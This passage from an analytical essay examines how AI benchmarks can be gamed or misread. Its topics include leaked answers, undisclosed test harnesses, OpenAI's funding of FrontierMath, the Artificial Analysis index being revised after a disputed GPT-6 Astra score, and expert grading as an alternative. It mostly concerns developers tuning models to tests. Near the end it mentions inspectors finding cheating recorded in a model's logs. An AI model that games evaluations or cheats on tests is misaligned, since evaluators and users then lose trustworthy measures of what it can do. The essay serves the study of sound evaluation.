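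However, the Ladder hides real improvements smaller than its margin until they add up. This matters little on a large test, where the margin can be small, but on a test of a few dozen problems, a margin wide enough to allow for luck would hide most of the differences between leading models. The Ladder also does nothing about leaked answers, and it works only if the operator alone can score the entries. Chatbot Arena showed developers the score of every private version, and a developer with its own copy of the questions can score as many versions as it likes.

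Kaggle's contests had little overfitting, even though most of them presumably showed entrants ordinary scores. The Ladder is therefore mainly useful when entrants are determined or the test is small.

### Test conditions and audit trails

Differences in test conditions can mislead people even when the questions are secure, so ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now lists the harness used for each result.

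A disagreement over OpenAI's o3 model shows what happens without such labels. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath. Epoch later tested the released o3, a different version, and got a lower score. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch as saying that OpenAI might have used a better harness, given the model more computing power, or run it on a different set of problems, 180 instead of 290. Outsiders could not tell how much each difference contributed because OpenAI had not published enough about its test.

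Ganhotra wants a general rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also have to publish how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the organisers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If some questions are cleaner than the rest, readers should also get a separate score for those.

A second score would have been useful for SWE-bench Verified, because OpenAI did not say which 82 of the 500 problems it had found faulty. The best model at the time had passed about 404 problems. Its score on the other 418 could have been anywhere from 77%, if it had passed all the faulty problems, to 97%, if it had passed none of them. With a list of the faulty problems, readers could have worked out the actual score.

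Ganhotra would apply the rule to companies' internal benchmarks too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a score of 73.1% on its own programming test, compared with 68.5% for the previous model. It gave no results for rivals and did not describe the test, so the figure serves mainly as advertising.

An audit trail mainly exposes faulty questions, leaks and unequal conditions. Keeping one takes a lot of skilled labour, and publishing a hidden requirement gives away part of the answer, so the organiser may then have to retire the question. Many benchmarks fall far short of this standard. In October 2026 Epoch published verdicts on four benchmarks, calling one verified and three flawed. It said it lacked enough information to judge another four (Mantell and Stewart).

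An audit trail also helps only people who read it, and buyers went on using scores whose footnotes admitted signs of memorisation.

### Gaming without contamination

AI developers can game a benchmark even if it has fresh questions, fixed conditions and a public audit, because they know which abilities it covers. Truong and colleagues isolate this problem in their theory of strategic evaluation by leaving out contamination.

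In the theory, a model's score on a task is its true ability at that task, so neither memorised answers nor lucky guesses can raise it. But if the list of tasks is published, the developer has no reason to train for anything else. Suppose the list contains only programming and mathematics in English. The resulting model may be excellent at both but poor at answering medical questions in Swahili. Its score is accurate but no longer indicates how useful the model is to society as a whole. Testing it on held-out programming questions would not help, because the model really can program.

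The remedy is to score the model on a task drawn at random from a secret list, so that the developer trains for every task it thinks might be on the list. Society's loss, compared with the best possible model, is then at most 4*Bd*, where *B* is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task. The number *d*, between 0 and 1, measures how far the developer's guess about the list is from what society needs. If the guess matches those needs, the loss is zero. But society can never lose more than *B* anyway, so the bound is uninformative once *d* reaches a quarter.

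An evaluator that keeps its test list secret benefits when developers overestimate how much the list covers. A developer that prepares for Swahili because it might come up helps Swahili speakers, even if the evaluator never considered the language. But secrecy achieves nothing if the developer correctly guesses that the list is all English.

A score from a single task is also too noisy to rank anyone. The evaluator can reduce the noise by drawing more tasks each round, but the developer then learns faster what the evaluator tends to test. With *N* tasks and *k* drawn per round, the paper's limit on the loss after *t* rounds grows with *kt*/(*kt* + *N*). With 400 tasks and 4 drawn per round, this fraction reaches 9% after ten rounds. With 40 drawn per round, it reaches 50%, but the typical error in each score is less than a third as large.

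An evaluator can keep a test useful by continuing to find out what it lacks, for instance from users' complaints, and adding it. Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds with 400 tasks that drew on eight skills, of which the evaluator at first tested only four. When the evaluator never changed which skills it tested, the loss kept growing. When it moved a tenth or a fifth of the test's weight towards the gaps in each round, the loss rose for a while and then fell. The worst policy was to publish everything and update rarely, which is how many benchmarks work. Updating is slow in practice. HELM, a large public leaderboard, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds a year.

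The theory depends on what developers believe, which is hard to observe. Truong and colleagues also concede that private benchmarks can make evaluators less accountable. If only the evaluator knows what is on the test, everyone else has to trust the evaluator.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Mathematicians wrote new problems for FrontierMath and kept them confidential, so the test looked well protected. The leading models of the time solved less than 2% of the problems. OpenAI then announced that its o3 model had solved 25%. In January, Meyer (2025) reported in the Fortune article *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known.

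Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes Epoch's arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing, for which OpenAI would get only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the benchmark came out in November 2024 and received permission only shortly before the announcement of o3.

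An Epoch director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that agreement. But a company that keeps such a promise can still test every version of a model on the questions and continue with whichever does best, which its rivals could not do.

Holding back part of a test offers some check on this. In the hardest part of FrontierMath, OpenAI had access to 28 of 48 problems and Epoch kept back the other 20, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. If OpenAI's models did much better on the 28, people would have reason to suspect a leak. But with so few problems, only a very large difference would be convincing. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems in two runs. Even if seven of them had been among the 28, luck alone would produce a split at least that favourable to OpenAI about 7% of the time, assuming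 both parts were equally hard.

Later results suggest that a high score doesn't require access. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 reached 87.8% on this part of the benchmark in September 2026, although OpenAI has exclusive access. FrontierMath probably measures mathematical ability. The secrecy about its funding harmed Epoch's reputation more than the funding harmed the test. Epoch has promised to disclose any future arrangements of this kind from the start, and its pages for the benchmark now name OpenAI as a funder.

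Evaluators accept money from developers partly because good questions are expensive to produce. Epoch says it approached several possible funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI. Running a finished test is cheap by comparison. Artificial Analysis spent $3,013.30 to run GPT-6 Astra on all nine tests in its index (Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*).

### An index revised after a disputed score

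That index became controversial when OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave the model 61 points, no more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five fewer than Fable 5.1. The Korean journalist 서 (2026) reports in *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?* that OpenAI's president was calling Astra a generational leap, and that some users concluded something was wrong with the index.

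The next day Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of the index, and two more followed by the end of October.

| Version | When in 2026 | Weight on private questions or answers | Astra against Sol | Astra against Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 3 September | 20% | Equal | 5 points behind |
| 4.2 | 4 September | 40% | 4 points ahead | Behind |
| 4.3 | September or October | 45% | 6 points ahead | Equal |
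| 5 | 27 October | 60% | Not reported | At least 2 points ahead |

In under eight weeks Astra gained at least seven points on Fable 5.1 because the test had changed.

Artificial Analysis said it had been planning version 5 for months and was releasing parts of it early because models were improving so quickly. It wanted more realistic tasks and more private ones, "to prevent gaming", and did not mention the dispute. The main addition was a test of long office projects. Artificial Analysis cannot have written this test overnight, because it had published Astra's result on it the day before. But it chose when to add the test and how much weight to give it.

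In its first report the company named four tests on which Astra had done worse than Sol, and by the end of October it had dropped all four. None of them counted towards the private share, so replacing them also served the stated aim, even if dropping them looks suspicious. An Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, came first in version 5, which does not suggest that the company wanted to please OpenAI. Astra had also ranked above Fable 5.1 on Epoch's separate index in September. The new versions are probably better measures than the old one.

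If an evaluator revises its test only when a result looks wrong, the test will gradually come to confirm what people already believed. The evaluator could reduce this risk by announcing revision dates in advance and running the old and new versions side by side for a while. Artificial Analysis held back changes during earlier launches to keep its index stable, and with version 5 it started a second index that tracks progress on one continuous scale.

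The index contains many other judgements. The company has to decide that programming counts for 25% and scientific work for another 25%, much as somebody had to choose a discount rate for dams. It also has to decide who marks the answers. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) began using an OpenAI model to grade some of them, including answers from OpenAI's rivals. It said it had picked this model for its agreement with human judgement, that most scores moved by less than a point, and that the largest gain went to a model from Meta. There is no sign of bias in these results.

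Sceptics can read a public test's questions and repeat the calculation, but they have to trust developers not to have trained on the answers. Hiding the questions reduces the need for that trust, but outsiders then have to trust the evaluator to write sound questions, mark the answers fairly, keep the questions from its sponsors and not revise them to suit anyone. Power found the same with audits, where people end up trusting the auditor instead of the hospital. In Porter's terms, a private test loses some mechanical objectivity, because outsiders cannot follow the rule and check the result.

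Evaluators have some partial remedies. They can publish a sample of questions that match the private ones in difficulty, as Artificial Analysis does for its test of factual knowledge. Two evaluators with different funders can test the same models. An evaluator can also keep questions secret until the test and publish everything afterwards, though it can then use each question only once.

### Relying more on judgement

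Frankel and Kartik showed that giving a score less weight than it seems to deserve reduces gaming, but something else then has to guide the decision. Expert judgement is one candidate, and First Proof (2026) uses it to test AI on research mathematics. In October 2026 it gave five AI systems ten new problems and 24 hours each. Thirty mathematicians then met for two days to grade the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Afterwards First Proof published the problems, the solutions, the referees' reports, the costs and the logs.

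The reviewers noticed weaknesses that an answer key would miss. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, but the reviewers found its references to earlier work adequate in only four. ProofCouncil, a harness built around Astra, solved nine, but a third of its answers got negative marks for their writing. Coaching an AI system on the test's format helps it little when experts read the whole argument.

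This approach is slow, and grading at most 50 solutions took 30 experts. Ten problems are also too few to rank close competitors. Anonymous grading makes it harder to favour a friend's system, but somebody still has to choose the five systems to test. Experts may also share a prejudice, and a panel of them might well have rated AlexNet poorly in 2012.

Advice from colleagues is faster, and seven of the eight researchers Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed relied on it. It is also hard to game, because a developer would have to win over many people who use the model for their own work. But the quality of the advice depends on the network. A student in a strong department hears from people who have tried every new model, while the owner of a small firm may know nobody who has. A new developer without connections may never get anyone to try its model. People in a network may also protect one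 another, as DARPA's grantees did.

Inspectors can catch what both scores and friends miss, such as cheating recorded in a model's logs. But they need access and skill, and someone has to act on their findings, which did not always happen with English ambulance services. Trusting professionals without putting much pressure on them also has drawbacks, as in Wales, where patients waited longer for ambulances.

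Judgement is also hard to defend in public. South Korea's government used the Artificial Analysis index as one part of a competition to choose developers of a national AI model. The entrant with the highest index score, Motif 3, was eliminated after the second round because it did badly in the overall assessment. The result set off an argument about benchmaxxing, as 서 reports. The officials may well have been right to look beyond the index, since a company can tune a model to it. But officials who overrule a published score have to explain themselves to the loser. A written record of their reasons, including what the assessors tried and what went wrong, is the closest officials can come to letting others check their judgement.
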